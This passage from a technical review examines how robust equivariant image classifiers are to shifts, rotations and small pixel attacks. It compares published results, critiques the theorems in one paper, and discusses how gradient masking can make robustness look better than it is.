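Later studies have tested parts of this attack. Michaeli and colleagues measured worst-case accuracy on ImageNet under shifts alone. They compared a baseline ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, with two modified versions. One uses Chaman and Dokmanić's adaptive subsampling and is exactly invariant to whole-pixel shifts. The other is their own alias-free version, which is also invariant to shifts by fractions of a pixel. All shifts wrapped around the edges of the image. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with worst-case accuracy in the last three columns.

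| Network | Original images | Whole-pixel shifts | Half-pixel grid | Other fractions of a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 82.12 | 76.63 | 73.65 | 77.82 |
| Adaptive subsampling | 82.11 | 82.11 | 79.68 | 76.31 |
| Alias-free | 81.04 | 81.04 | 81.04 | 81.04 |

The network with adaptive subsampling was perfectly stable under whole-pixel shifts but slightly worse than the baseline under some fractional ones. Its exact guarantee for whole-pixel shifts did not reliably protect it against the shifts in between, much as a p4 network's guarantee for quarter turns does not reliably protect it against other angles. The alias-free network scored 1.1 points below the baseline on the original images and 7.4 points above it on the half-pixel grid.

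The alias-free network also outperformed the others on shifts outside its guarantee. When Michaeli and colleagues added a black border and shifted the pictures by up to 8 pixels with bilinear interpolation, it led by more than 4 points on the largest grid. It was also the most robust when they moved the cropping window over a larger photograph, so that new content entered at one side. As pictures were artificially corrupted more severely, the other networks' relative loss of accuracy from shifts grew from 5% to as much as 23%. Learned invariance evidently weakens on pictures unlike the training data. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) extend the design to vision transformers, which use attention to combine information from different parts of an image, and report better robustness to adversarial shifts than other models of similar size.

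*Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) provides related evidence on rotations of 3D shapes. It starts from a rotation-equivariant classifier of point clouds (lists of points in space) and adds a positional signal that breaks the symmetry to make training easier. Removing the signal after training restores strict equivariance. The version that kept the signal was competitive or slightly better in ordinary tests, but the strictly equivariant version was more robust when an adversary picked the worst of several random rotations, and its advantage grew with the number of rotations. However, rotating a list of coordinates needs no interpolation, so this network avoids the errors that the pixel grid introduces into an image classifier's equivariance.

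The closest later test on images is in *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (2022), which measures worst-case accuracy over a full rotation in one-degree steps but does not include shifts.

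## How far does accuracy at the worst angle fall below the average over a full turn?

An adversary who can rotate an image by any angle has far more options than one limited to 10 or 30 degrees. But the full range also includes quarter turns, so a p4 network's guarantee now covers some of the rotated images.

### Averages on rotated digits

The results that made equivariant networks known, such as the low error rates of p4 networks and Harmonic Networks on rotated MNIST, are averages. Weiler and Cesa's 2019 steerable networks had even lower errors. *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* reports an error of 0.69% for a network with 16 rotations that uses their public code. Each digit in the benchmark appears at only one angle, so these results can't show whether a network would misclassify the same digit at another angle.

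In *Training or Architecture?*, Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2021) measured both average and worst-case accuracy by rotating every test image through a full turn in 1-degree steps, without shifts. That paper compared ways of training an ordinary network with their own canonicalisation method, orbit mapping. Their longer 2022 paper, *A Simple Strategy*, added architectures with rotation symmetry to the comparison.

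### A full turn in one-degree steps

For CIFAR-10, Gandikota and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks from scratch but did not include a G-CNN. The closest substitute is *rotation pooling*, which passes copies of the image rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees through the same ordinary network and pools the features before the final classification. This makes the classifier exactly invariant to quarter turns, like a p4 network with an invariant output, but takes four times the computation of a single pass.

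The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs. Adversarial training used the worst of ten random rotations of each image, and one version added the KL penalty of Yang and colleagues. The two transformer networks, which estimate the rotation and undo it, also trained on rotated images.

| Method | Original images | Average | Worst case | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.98 | 40.06 | 1.31 | 38.75 |
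| Rotation augmentation | 85.54 | 75.99 | 44.71 | 31.28 |
| Adversarial training | 69.32 | 68.54 | 50.21 | 18.33 |
| Adversarial training, KL penalty | 72.28 | 70.29 | 51.05 | 19.24 |
| Spatial Transformer | 83.74 | 78.86 | 54.03 | 24.83 |
| Equivariant Transformer | 84.39 | 80.30 | 64.08 | 16.22 |
| Rotation pooling | 93.56 | 66.46 | 20.22 | 46.24 |
| Rotation pooling, augmented | 91.40 | 84.65 | 67.28 | 17.37 |
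| Orbit mapping | 87.99 | 84.12 | 68.60 | 15.52 |
| Orbit mapping, augmented | 85.40 | 81.82 | 71.09 | 10.73 |
| Rotation pooling, orbit mapping | 91.94 | 88.77 | 76.26 | 12.51 |
| Rotation pooling, orbit mapping, augmented | 90.47 | 87.92 | 80.07 | 7.85 |

The network with rotation pooling and no augmentation has the widest gap in the table, even though it gives exactly the same answer at all four quarter turns. If it were tested only at those angles, its average and worst-case accuracy would both be 93.56%. Over the full turn, it misclassifies about four in five images at one or more angles, although its invariance leaves the adversary only 90 distinct angles to try.

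Rotation augmentation nearly doubles the ordinary network's average accuracy, to 76%, but the network still misclassifies more than half of the test images at one or more angles. Here too, the average alone overstates how well the network handles worst-case rotations.

Yang and colleagues' penalty let an ordinary network match or beat a p4m network on small rotations and shifts, but over a full turn, adversarial training with the same kind of penalty reached only 51.05%, against 67.28% for rotation pooling with plain random augmentation. One likely reason is that ten random angles cover a 60-degree window fairly densely but are 36 degrees apart on average over 360 degrees, where the network also has to learn to recognise each object in every orientation. A network with rotation pooling has to learn only a quarter of the circle, because its symmetry covers the rest. The comparison is not entirely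 fair, since rotation pooling uses more computation at test time. However, adversarial training was the slowest method to train, at 72 seconds per pass through the training data against 18 for standard training.

A small gap is not always a good sign. Adversarial training has a gap of 18 points partly because its average is low. It lowered accuracy on the original images by almost 25 points and raised worst-case accuracy by 5.5 points over random augmentation.

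### Orbit mapping

The *orbit* of an image is the set of all its rotated versions. Orbit mapping uses a fixed rule to pick one member of that set as the image's canonical form.

Gandikota and colleagues use the image's brightness gradient for the rule. At each point, the gradient is an arrow in the direction in which the picture gets brighter fastest. The method adds up these arrows over a set Z, which consists of two circles around the centre of the image:

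m = ∫_Z ∇u(z) dz,

where u(z) is the brightness at point z. It then rotates the picture until m points upwards. The angle α̂ for this comes from

(cos α̂, sin α̂) = m / ‖m‖.

When the picture turns by θ, every arrow turns by θ and moves to another point on the same circle. The sum contains the same arrows, each turned by θ, so m also turns by θ. Suppose m points at 70 degrees. The method turns the picture by 20 degrees so that m points upwards, at 90. If an adversary first turns the picture by 30 degrees, m points at 100 degrees and the method turns the picture back by 10. The net turn is 20 degrees in both cases, so the classifier receives the same picture.

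The formula in the 2021 paper used only the arccosine of one component of m, which is the same for equal turns to the left and right. The later formula determines both the sine and the cosine, so the angle is unique unless m is zero.

If m is exactly zero, no direction is preferred and the rule fails. This rarely happens with real images, but a small m is almost as bad, because rotating a digital image requires resampling, which slightly changes the gradients. A sideways error of 0.5 from resampling turns m by about 3 degrees if m has length 10, but by 45 degrees if m has length 0.5, and the classifier then receives a noticeably different picture.

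To limit such errors, the method blurs the image and interpolates between pixels to get a continuous function, so it can compute gradients exactly along the circles. Gandikota and colleagues tested this by rotating CIFAR-10 images in 1-degree steps and recording the final orientation. Its standard deviation was below 4 degrees for over 44% of the images and below 10 degrees for over 78%. The orientation varied more for the remaining fifth or so, so an adversary may be able to find an angle at which the correction goes wrong. Estimating gradients by subtracting neighbouring pixels made the orientation less stable, and it was least stable when the method used only the next pixel on one side.

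Orbit mapping raised the ordinary network's worst-case accuracy from 1.31% to 68.60% without augmentation, and it added only half a second to each pass through the training data. It beat the Equivariant Transformer, which had to learn its correction from rotated images. However, it lowered accuracy on the original images by 6 points. The orientation it gives each picture is consistent but not meaningful, so two photographs of cars may end up facing different ways, and the classifier can no longer rely on cars usually being upright.

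Adding the mapping to the augmented CIFAR-10 network after training raised worst-case accuracy from 44.71% to 52.18% but lowered average accuracy from 75.99% to 69.31%. The attack and the correction each resample the image, and the network had not been trained on images resampled twice.

Tests on 3D point clouds, which rotate without interpolation, suggest how much of the remaining gap comes from pixels. Gandikota and colleagues aligned each cloud with the directions in which its points spread out most, then tested PointNet, a standard point-cloud classifier, under 256 rotations. Accuracy was 75.36% on the original shapes, and both the average and the worst case over the rotations were the same, leaving no gap. With rotation augmentation instead of alignment, the average was 64.75% and the worst case 45.53%. Here too, alignment lowered accuracy on upright shapes, which was 85.31% without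 it.

### Skin lesions, birds and the share due to augmentation

Gandikota and colleagues repeated the image tests on two other datasets, starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet. HAM10000 contains photographs of skin lesions, which have no natural upright position, and CUB-200 contains mostly upright photographs of 200 bird species. The six entries per dataset below are worst-case accuracies in per cent. Comparing the rows separates the effect of the architecture from that of augmentation.

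| Method | CIFAR-10 | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.31 | 82.52 | 8.07 |
| Ordinary network, augmented | 44.71 | 82.30 | 41.01 |
| Rotation pooling | 20.22 | 88.16 | 59.04 |
| Rotation pooling, augmented | 67.28 | 88.12 | 62.82 |
| Rotation pooling, orbit mapping | 76.26 | 89.81 | 69.19 |
| Rotation pooling, orbit mapping, augmented | 80.07 | 89.30 | 67.78 |

On CIFAR-10, augmentation added 47 points to a network with rotation pooling, while rotation pooling added 23 points to an augmented network. The two gains were nearly additive, so augmentation and rotation pooling were fixing largely different failures.

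On birds, the architecture mattered more. Rotation pooling alone beat augmentation alone by 18 points. Adding augmentation gained less than 4 more and lowered accuracy on upright birds from 76.80% to 73.47%. A plausible reason is that one of the four copies is always within 45 degrees of upright. A network trained on a million ImageNet photographs may still recognise a bird tilted by up to 45 degrees, whereas a small network trained from scratch on 32-pixel pictures often fails at such tilts. The bird photographs are also larger, at 224 pixels, so rotation damages them less.

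Augmentation had no measurable effect for skin lesions, where the training images already show lesions in all orientations. The ordinary network's average accuracy was 91.73%, only 2 points below its accuracy on the original images, but its worst-case accuracy was 9 points below that average. So training data without a preferred orientation can produce a good average and still leave many images that the network misclassifies at some angle. Rotation pooling cut the gap between average and worst-case accuracy to less than 4 points. The validation set had 1,103 images, so one percentage point is about 11 images, and the differences among the last four rows are too small to rank those methods.

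Combining orbit mapping with rotation pooling also worked well on all three datasets. Pooling seems to compensate for some errors in the estimated orientation, because if the mapping is wrong by about 90 degrees, one of the four copies still has the intended orientation.

### An adversary who chooses the interpolation

A rotation attack has to resample the picture, and the adversary can decide how. *Nearest-neighbour* interpolation copies the closest pixel and leaves jagged edges. *Bicubic* interpolation combines sixteen pixels and keeps edges sharper than the bilinear interpolation used in all the results above. Gandikota and colleagues tested all three on CIFAR-10, with these worst-case accuracies in per cent:

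| Method | Nearest | Bilinear | Bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation augmentation | 45.50 | 44.71 | 50.50 |
| Adversarial training | 36.95 | 50.21 | 49.73 |
| Equivariant Transformer | 59.40 | 64.08 | 68.75 |
| Rotation pooling | 3.14 | 20.22 | 27.88 |
| Rotation pooling, augmented | 66.52 | 67.28 | 72.35 |
| Rotation pooling, orbit mapping | 42.01 | 76.26 | 81.46 |
| Rotation pooling, orbit mapping, augmented | 74.51 | 80.07 | 83.76 |

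If an adversary can choose any of the three, each network's accuracy is at most the lowest of its three figures. The accuracy of rotation pooling with orbit mapping then drops from 76% to at most 42%, which is below that of an augmented network with pooling alone.

Augmentation in these experiments used nearest-neighbour rotations. With rotation pooling and orbit mapping in place, it added less than 4 points against bilinear attacks but more than 32 against nearest-neighbour ones. A good part of its benefit to a network with built-in symmetry therefore comes from exposure to jagged edges, which no rotation group covers. Adversarial training had the opposite bias because it used bilinear rotations, and it lost 13 points when the attack switched to nearest-neighbour.

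When training used all three kinds of interpolation and rotated only some of the images in each batch, the best network's accuracy rose from 80.07% to 82.71% against attacks that used bilinear interpolation, but fell from 74.51% to 70.18% against attacks that used nearest-neighbour interpolation.

Higher resolution doesn't remove the problem. On the bird photographs, rotation pooling scored 59.04% against bilinear rotations and 36.06% against nearest-neighbour ones. With augmentation, it scored 62.82% and 57.22%.

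### Steerable networks on rotated digits

Gandikota and colleagues tested equivariant layers on rotated MNIST, using two versions of a network by Weiler and Cesa. One version is equivariant to 4 rotations and the other to 16. Both are also equivariant to mirror reflections in their early layers but not in later ones, so that they can still tell a shape from its mirror image. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the images again rotated in 1-degree steps.

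| Rotations and training | Original images | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, augmented | 99.19 | 99.11 | 98.39 |
| 4, orbit mapping | 98.86 | 98.74 | 98.31 |
| 4, augmented, orbit mapping | 98.99 | 98.90 | 98.60 |
| 16, augmented | 99.31 | 99.27 | 98.89 |
| 16, orbit mapping | 99.21 | 99.11 | 98.82 |
| 16, augmented, orbit mapping | 99.28 | 99.23 | 99.04 |

The gaps are tiny compared with those on CIFAR-10, and two features of the data help explain this. The training digits already have random angles, so even a network trained "without augmentation" is trained on digits in every orientation. The digits also have a black background, which matches the black corners that rotation creates.

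The gap is more noticeable in the error rates. The augmented network with 4 rotations gets 0.89% of rotated digits wrong on average, but it gets nearly twice as many, 1.61%, wrong at one or more angles. With 16 rotations, the figures are 0.73% and 1.11%. The finer group lowers the worst-case error by about a third, as expected if it leaves smaller intervals between guaranteed angles. However, training took 42 seconds per pass through the data instead of 4.5.

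Without augmentation or orbit mapping, the network with 4 rotations had a worst-case accuracy of 96.84%. Augmentation alone raised this to 98.39%, roughly halving the error, even though the training set already contained many rotated digits. Orbit mapping alone did almost as well, and made this network more robust than the one with 16 rotations trained without either method. Training on extra rotations therefore still helped, even in the setting most favourable to equivariant layers.

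### Quarter turns in a Mamba network

Studies from 2026 extend equivariance to newer architectures, but they report accuracy as an average or at single angles rather than the worst case over a full turn. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adapts VMamba, which reads an image's patches in sequence along four paths and carries a summary of earlier patches forward. Rotating the image changes the reading order. The adapted version, EQ-VMamba, uses four paths that map onto one another under quarter turns, shares weights between them and averages over orientations at the end, so quarter turns don't change its class predictions.

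They trained both networks on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, under four ranges of rotation augmentation. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Rotations in training | VMamba, upright | VMamba, lowest of the three other quarter turns | EQ-VMamba, all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.96 | 74.86 | 88.54 |
| Up to 30° either way | 87.80 | 75.72 | 88.58 |
| Up to 120° either way | 86.52 | 79.12 | 88.44 |
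| Up to 180° either way | 86.50 | 85.00 | 88.48 |

These are accuracies at each angle over the whole test set. For EQ-VMamba they equal the worst-case accuracy over quarter turns, because each image gets the same answer at all four angles. VMamba's answers can change with the angle, so although its accuracies after full augmentation lie between 85.00% and 86.50% at the four angles, its per-image worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 42% to 85%, depending on how many of the same images fail at each angle.

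Augmentation changed EQ-VMamba's results by at most 0.14 points, as expected if the tests include only angles that the symmetry already covers. It could still matter at other angles. Because the network's scores repeat every 90 degrees, training on rotations of up to 30 degrees either way covers 240 of the 360 degrees, and 45 degrees either way would cover the whole circle. Zhao and colleagues also tested networks every 15 degrees using nearest-neighbour interpolation. EQ-VMamba kept its accuracy much better than VMamba across the range, while the accuracy of Spectral VMamba, an earlier rotation-invariant design, dropped sharply between multiples of 90 degrees. These tests again measured accuracy separately at each angle, so they can't rule out that each image has some angle at which the network misclassifies it.

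The study also compares equivariant layers with output averaging, which is closely related to rotation pooling. Running a narrower VMamba on four rotated copies of each input and averaging the outputs gives the same exact guarantee with a similar amount of computation. It scored 84.50%, about 4 points below EQ-VMamba. Sharing information between orientations inside the network apparently produces better features, so Gandikota and colleagues' results for rotation pooling may understate how well a good equivariant architecture could perform.

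### When 45 degrees belongs to the group

In *GC-LIF*, Luu, Luu and Thang (2026) built equivariant spiking networks, whose neurons accumulate input over several time steps and emit a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. These neurons can break equivariance even if the convolutions are perfectly equivariant. If a neuron has a threshold of 0.5 and the one at the rotated position has a threshold of 1.5, an input of 1.0 produces a pulse in one orientation and none in the other. They prove that equivariance requires thresholds and leak rates to match at all positions that the group exchanges.

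The tests cover the groups D4 (quarter turns and mirror reflections, 8 members) and D8 (45-degree turns and reflections, 16 members). The table gives the percentage accuracy of small networks, *averaged* over all members of the group, on CIFAR-10 and on KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters.

| Network and training | KMNIST, D4 | KMNIST, D8 | CIFAR-10, D4 | CIFAR-10, D8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
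| Ordinary CNN | 28.51 | 21.39 | 46.59 | 38.80 |
| G-CNN | 92.09 | 57.51 | 83.74 | 67.97 |
| Spiking G-CNN | 81.44 | 53.64 | 77.24 | 63.36 |
| Ordinary CNN, augmented | 75.15 | 68.77 | 73.54 | 67.44 |
| G-CNN, augmented | 92.11 | 93.19 | 83.69 | 82.33 |
| Spiking G-CNN, augmented | 81.62 | 82.14 | 77.31 | 75.72 |

Under D4, the equivariant networks are exactly invariant, so their average accuracy over the 8 transformations is also their worst-case accuracy, and augmentation adds nothing. The D8 networks have 45-degree turns built in, yet without augmentation they did far worse. Half of D8's transformations are those of D4, which are exact. If the D8 G-CNN scored about 92% on those KMNIST images, as the D4 version did, its overall average of 57.51% implies about 23% on the other half. Building in the 45-degree turns evidently gave little protection at that angle, where both the 3×3 filters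 and the image need resampling.

Training on images transformed by members of D8 raised the G-CNN's accuracy to 93.19%, well above the augmented ordinary CNN's 68.77%. That result required both the architecture and the augmentation. The D8 figures are averages over 16 transformations, so accuracy at each image's worst transformation could be much lower. The tests also don't include angles between the multiples of 45 degrees.

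An earlier version of the experiment gave misleading averages. The spiking network scored 89.57% on upright KMNIST images but only 80.41% on images given random quarter turns. The network is provably invariant to quarter turns, so a single trained network would score the same on both. Luu and colleagues found that the two scores came from separately trained networks, each chosen by its best test score, and switched to testing one network on every transformed copy of the images.

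### Accuracy on upright images

Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, built a C4-equivariant version of ConvNeXt and compared it with the original on nine datasets. In their analysis of continuous rotations, they trained on images rotated by up to 30 degrees but tested on upright ones. The results therefore show how this augmentation affects accuracy on upright images, but not the average or worst-case accuracy across angles. Accuracy fell by about 2 points for the original network and 1.1 points for the C4 network, though the C4 network improved on four of the nine datasets.

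The C4 network in that comparison keeps the four orientations separate and feeds them to a linear classifier, so its features are equivariant but its predictions are not invariant. After a quarter turn, 69% of its predictions stayed the same, barely more than the ordinary ConvNeXt's 66%. Training the ordinary ConvNeXt on quarter turns raised its share to 90%. Hölzl and colleagues also tested a C4 version with an invariant output, whose predictions cannot change under a quarter turn, but it was about 5 points less accurate on upright images. The C4 network with the best ordinary accuracy therefore lacks the guarantee at quarter turns.

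## Do equivariant networks resist small changes to pixel values?

The symmetry guarantee does not cover L-infinity attacks, but an equivariant architecture could still help against them through the features a network learns. In early work, Dumont and colleagues found that FGSM and DeepFool fooled nearly all of their networks, equivariant or not. In the NeurIPS paper *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, however, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) report that equivariant layers make a classifier far more robust to pixel attacks without adversarial training.

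### Parallel, cascaded and fully equivariant designs

Wang and colleagues started from ordinary CNNs with 4 or 10 convolutional layers and added equivariant layers in several ways.

The *parallel* design replaces the first layer with two parallel branches, an ordinary convolution and a p4 convolution, each applied to the image. A larger version adds a scale branch, which resizes the image by several factors, applies the same convolution to each copy and brings the results back to a common size. The network stacks all branches' feature maps and passes them to ordinary layers. A *weighted* version sums the outputs with learned weights instead of stacking them. The *cascaded* design places ordinary and equivariant layers one after another. In the *fully equivariant* networks, every convolution is a p4 convolution.

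Only the fully equivariant networks preserve the symmetry from layer to layer. In the parallel design, a quarter turn of the image changes the p4 branch's features in a known way, but no fixed rule describes how the ordinary branch's features change. The ordinary layers that follow would break the symmetry even if both branches preserved it.

### Accuracy under FGSM and PGD

In the slides for their talk, Wang and colleagues compare fully equivariant networks with ordinary ones of the same depth on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

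| Network | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | FGSM, ε = 0.05 | PGD, ε = 0.05 | FGSM, ε = 0.10 | PGD, ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 4 layers | 29.3 | 3.03 | 18.47 | 0.01 | 15.35 | 0.00 |
| p4, 4 layers | 65.7 | 52.2 | 47.1 | 15.9 | 38.0 | 7.0 |
| Ordinary, 10 layers | 33.2 | 11.0 | 18.60 | 0.14 | 12.93 | 0.00 |
| p4, 10 layers | 73.01 | 64.96 | 60.23 | 37.80 | 44.93 | 12.46 |

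At ε = 0.01, the 10-layer p4 network was 54 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one under PGD. The parallel design with rotation and scale branches did equally well, with 75.08% accuracy under FGSM and 64.82% under PGD. On CIFAR-100, it scored 39.97% under FGSM and 29.62% under PGD, while the ordinary network scored 13.60% and 2.50%. Standard deviations over five training runs were below one point, so chance doesn't explain the gains.

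It is less clear that symmetry explains these gains. When Wang and colleagues tested the branches separately on CIFAR-100, the rotation branch raised accuracy under PGD from 2.49% to 24.72%. The scale branch, which has no rotation symmetry, raised it to 21.34%. The similar gains could mean that both symmetries are useful, or that the improvement comes from something the branches share, such as a wider first layer. A control with an added branch of ordinary convolutions would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include one or report the networks' parameter counts.

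The cascaded and weighted designs also contain equivariant layers, but that was not enough to make them robust. With 10 layers, their accuracy fell below 15% under FGSM and almost to zero under PGD at the larger budgets. Wang and colleagues attribute this to redundant features in the cascaded design and over-reliance on the learned weights in the weighted one.

They also argue that the benefit of equivariance grows with depth, because the 10-layer p4 network beat the 4-layer one, whereas depth often makes ordinary CNNs more vulnerable. But in their own tests at ε = 0.01, depth helped the ordinary network too. Going from 4 to 10 layers raised its accuracy under PGD by about 8 points, compared with about 13 for the p4 network.

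### A small budget and a surprising score

With pixel values between 0 and 1, ε = 0.01 is 2.55/255, less than a third of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The paper's closest budget to 8/255 is ε = 0.03, or 7.65/255. At that budget, the 10-layer p4 network scored 67.09% under FGSM and 52.37% under PGD.

An appendix compares this network with an ordinary CNN that Wang and colleagues trained on PGD examples. These are the accuracies under PGD, in per cent:

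| Network | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN, adversarial training | 67.0 | 60.4 | 54.0 | 42.1 |
| p4 network, no adversarial training | 64.96 | 58.87 | 52.37 | 37.80 |

Under PGD, the adversarially trained network leads the p4 network at every perturbation budget, by about 2 points at the smallest and 4 at ε = 0.05. Under FGSM, a weaker attack, the p4 network leads at ε = 0.03 and 0.05. The paper calls its PGD results "competitive", which is fair if the numbers are right.

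That would be a remarkable result, because networks without adversarial training usually lose most of their accuracy under strong attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many image classifiers, reports that AutoAttack reduced nearly all such networks to below 10% accuracy. Even the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored only 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Either the p4 network is a rare exception or the attack on it was too weak.

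Even at face value, 52% is well short of what adversarial training can achieve. The security researcher Carlini's website has a copy of the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from about early 2024. Its top two entries have 71.07% and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, and about 93% on unaltered images. Both used 50 million additional synthetic images in training, so they took far more computation to train than a 10-layer CNN. But the p4 network is almost 19 points behind them, even though it faced a weaker attack with a slightly smaller perturbation budget.

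### Equal gradients are not small gradients

Wang and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem about gradients. Let m(x) be the margin between the predicted class and another class, and let P be the matrix that gives an image a quarter turn. If the network's scores are invariant, then m(Px) = m(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives

Pᵀ ∇m(Px) = ∇m(x), and so ∇m(Px) = P ∇m(x).

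‖∇m(Px)‖ = ‖P ∇m(x)‖ = ‖∇m(x)‖.

The last step holds because P only rearranges the entries of the gradient. The margin is therefore equally sensitive to pixel changes at an image and at its three rotated copies.

The size of the gradient matters because a small L-infinity attack can reduce the margin by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Dividing the margin by that sum roughly estimates the ε an attacker needs to change the prediction. CLEVER, the robustness score that Wang and colleagues use in their theory, is the same ratio but uses an estimate of the largest gradient near the image. They conclude that equivariant networks have tighter CLEVER bounds, but they don't report CLEVER scores for any of their networks.

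A classifier can be equally sensitive to pixel changes in all four orientations and still be highly sensitive to them. For example, a classifier that labels a photograph "day" if its average brightness is above 0.5 and "night" otherwise is exactly invariant to quarter turns. If the margin is the average brightness minus 0.5, the absolute values of its gradient sum to 1 for every image. A photograph with an average brightness of 0.505 has a margin of 0.005, so darkening every pixel by 0.006 changes the label in all four orientations. This change is about a fifth of the 8/255 budget.

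The proof wrongly sets the largest gradient *near* an image equal to the gradient *at* the image. The derivation compares x with its rotated copies, not with x + δ for a small pixel change δ, so the gradient may be much larger a short distance away. The proof also relies on any orthogonal matrix preserving every norm, which is true of quarter turns, because they rearrange pixels, but not in general. For example, rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which raises the sum of the absolute values from 1 to about 1.41.

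If a network is exactly invariant to quarter turns, noise that fools it on one picture also fools it on a turned copy when the noise is turned too, and the turned noise stays within the same size limit. A proof that no attack within that limit works on the upright picture therefore also covers the three turned ones. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* addresses robustness for molecules and point clouds, where even a large rotation may leave the input's meaning unchanged and the correct output sometimes has to change with the input.

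Wang and colleagues' second theorem splits a pixel change into a part along the image's orbit and a part perpendicular to it. According to the theorem, the gradient varies far more with the perpendicular part. But the orbit of an image under C4 is just four separate images, so every small pixel change counts as perpendicular. Continuous rotation would add one direction along the orbit, out of the 3,072 in which a CIFAR-10 image can change. Pixel attacks use the perpendicular directions, for which Wang and colleagues write in their proof that "the equivariant structure offers no constraint on the variation of the gradient".

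Both theorems assume that the whole network is equivariant, so neither covers a network with an ordinary branch. Yet the parallel design with rotation and scale branches scored 64.82% under PGD at ε = 0.01, nearly the same as the fully equivariant network's 64.96%. If the theorems explained the robustness, the design that violates their assumption should have done worse.

For the scale branch, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that resizing changes the norm and argue instead that combining gradients from several scales should smooth them. The average of several gradients is never longer than the longest of them, but averaging can also shrink the margin, and training can compensate by increasing the weights. The weighted design, which adds its branches together, fits this argument better than the stacked design does, but it was among the least robust.

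### Attacks on corrupted photographs

The paper's results on CIFAR-10C suggest the opposite. CIFAR-10C contains CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. Wang and colleagues attacked these images too. The table gives mean accuracy over the 19 kinds, in per cent.

| Network | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
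| Ordinary CNN | 7.28 | 1.34 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Cascaded | 2.76 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Parallel, rotation | 13.59 | 3.28 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| Parallel, rotation and scale | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Weighted, rotation and scale | 3.01 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The design with rotation and scale branches was the most robust of the five on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but it did worse than the plain CNN on all 19 kinds of corruption at ε = 0.01. The parallel design with only a rotation branch did best on all 19, but its mean accuracy was below 14%. At ε = 0.04, every network got less than 1% of images right.

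Wang and colleagues don't name the attack or say how deep the networks were in this test. The attack was probably PGD, because the ordinary CNN's accuracy of 0.15% at ε = 0.04 is close to its 0.14% under PGD at ε = 0.05 and far from its 18.60% under FGSM. If the networks had 10 layers, corruption lowered accuracy at ε = 0.01 from 11.0% to 7.3% for the ordinary CNN and from 64.8% to 3.0% for the rotation-and-scale design.

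Corruption alone is unlikely to explain such a drop, because the rotation-and-scale design scored only 8.38% even on images with altered brightness, which are usually still easy to recognise. Perhaps the two tests used different networks or attack settings. If not, the robustness depended on details of clean CIFAR-10 images that even mild processing removes. Either way, the 65% is not a reliable estimate of how the design would perform on slightly different pictures.

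### Checking for masked gradients

A gradient attack can fail even when a small pixel change would fool the network, because the gradient doesn't point towards that change. Researchers call this gradient masking. Suppose a network's score for the correct class is 200 above all the others. The probabilities of the other classes are then so small that a computer typically rounds them to zero, so the gradient of the usual loss is also zero. FGSM takes the sign of zero and leaves the image unchanged. Dividing all the scores by 100 would give the attack a usable gradient without changing any prediction. The network would look less robust, although an attacker could fool it with the same images as before.

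Several checks can reveal the problem:

- PGD with more steps and restarts should not lower accuracy much further.
- An attack that uses no gradients should not do better than PGD. One example is Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help.
- Adversarial images made for another network should not fool the network more often than a direct attack.
- Accuracy should fall to zero as the budget grows.

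Square Attack is the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, and one of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD uses a loss that avoids the scaling problem above. AutoAttack can still miss weaknesses, so the copy of the RobustBench table on Carlini's website also lists the best known robust accuracy and marks entries whose AutoAttack result may be unreliable.

Wang and colleagues ran only FGSM and PGD. They don't report the number of PGD steps, the step size or any restarts, and they didn't use AutoAttack, a gradient-free attack or images transferred from another network. PGD was stronger than FGSM throughout, and accuracy fell steadily as ε grew, which is some reassurance that the attacks worked properly. But at ε = 0.10, more than three times the usual budget, the 10-layer p4 network still scored 12.46% under PGD, whereas the ordinary network scored zero. The p4 network might really be that robust,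 or a longer attack might have reduced its accuracy to zero too.

Gains under FGSM and PGD may not carry over to AutoAttack. In *Beyond Accuracy*, two training setups improved robustness under FGSM and PGD but left it unchanged under AutoAttack, though the differences weren't statistically significant. The paper used FGSM and PGD for its main results because AutoAttack succeeded so often that it left little to compare. That choice makes sense for ranking ordinary models, but not for deciding whether a new design is robust.

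Wang and colleagues also measure maximum invariant perturbation, which they define as the largest change to an image that leaves the prediction the same. On one image, it was 0.16 for the ordinary CNN and 0.44 for the parallel design; on another, it was 0.05 and 0.15. Worst-case robustness, however, depends on the smallest change that alters the prediction. A network's prediction might stay the same after large changes to the sky behind an aeroplane but become wrong after a tiny change to the wing.

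### One pixel in a galaxy image

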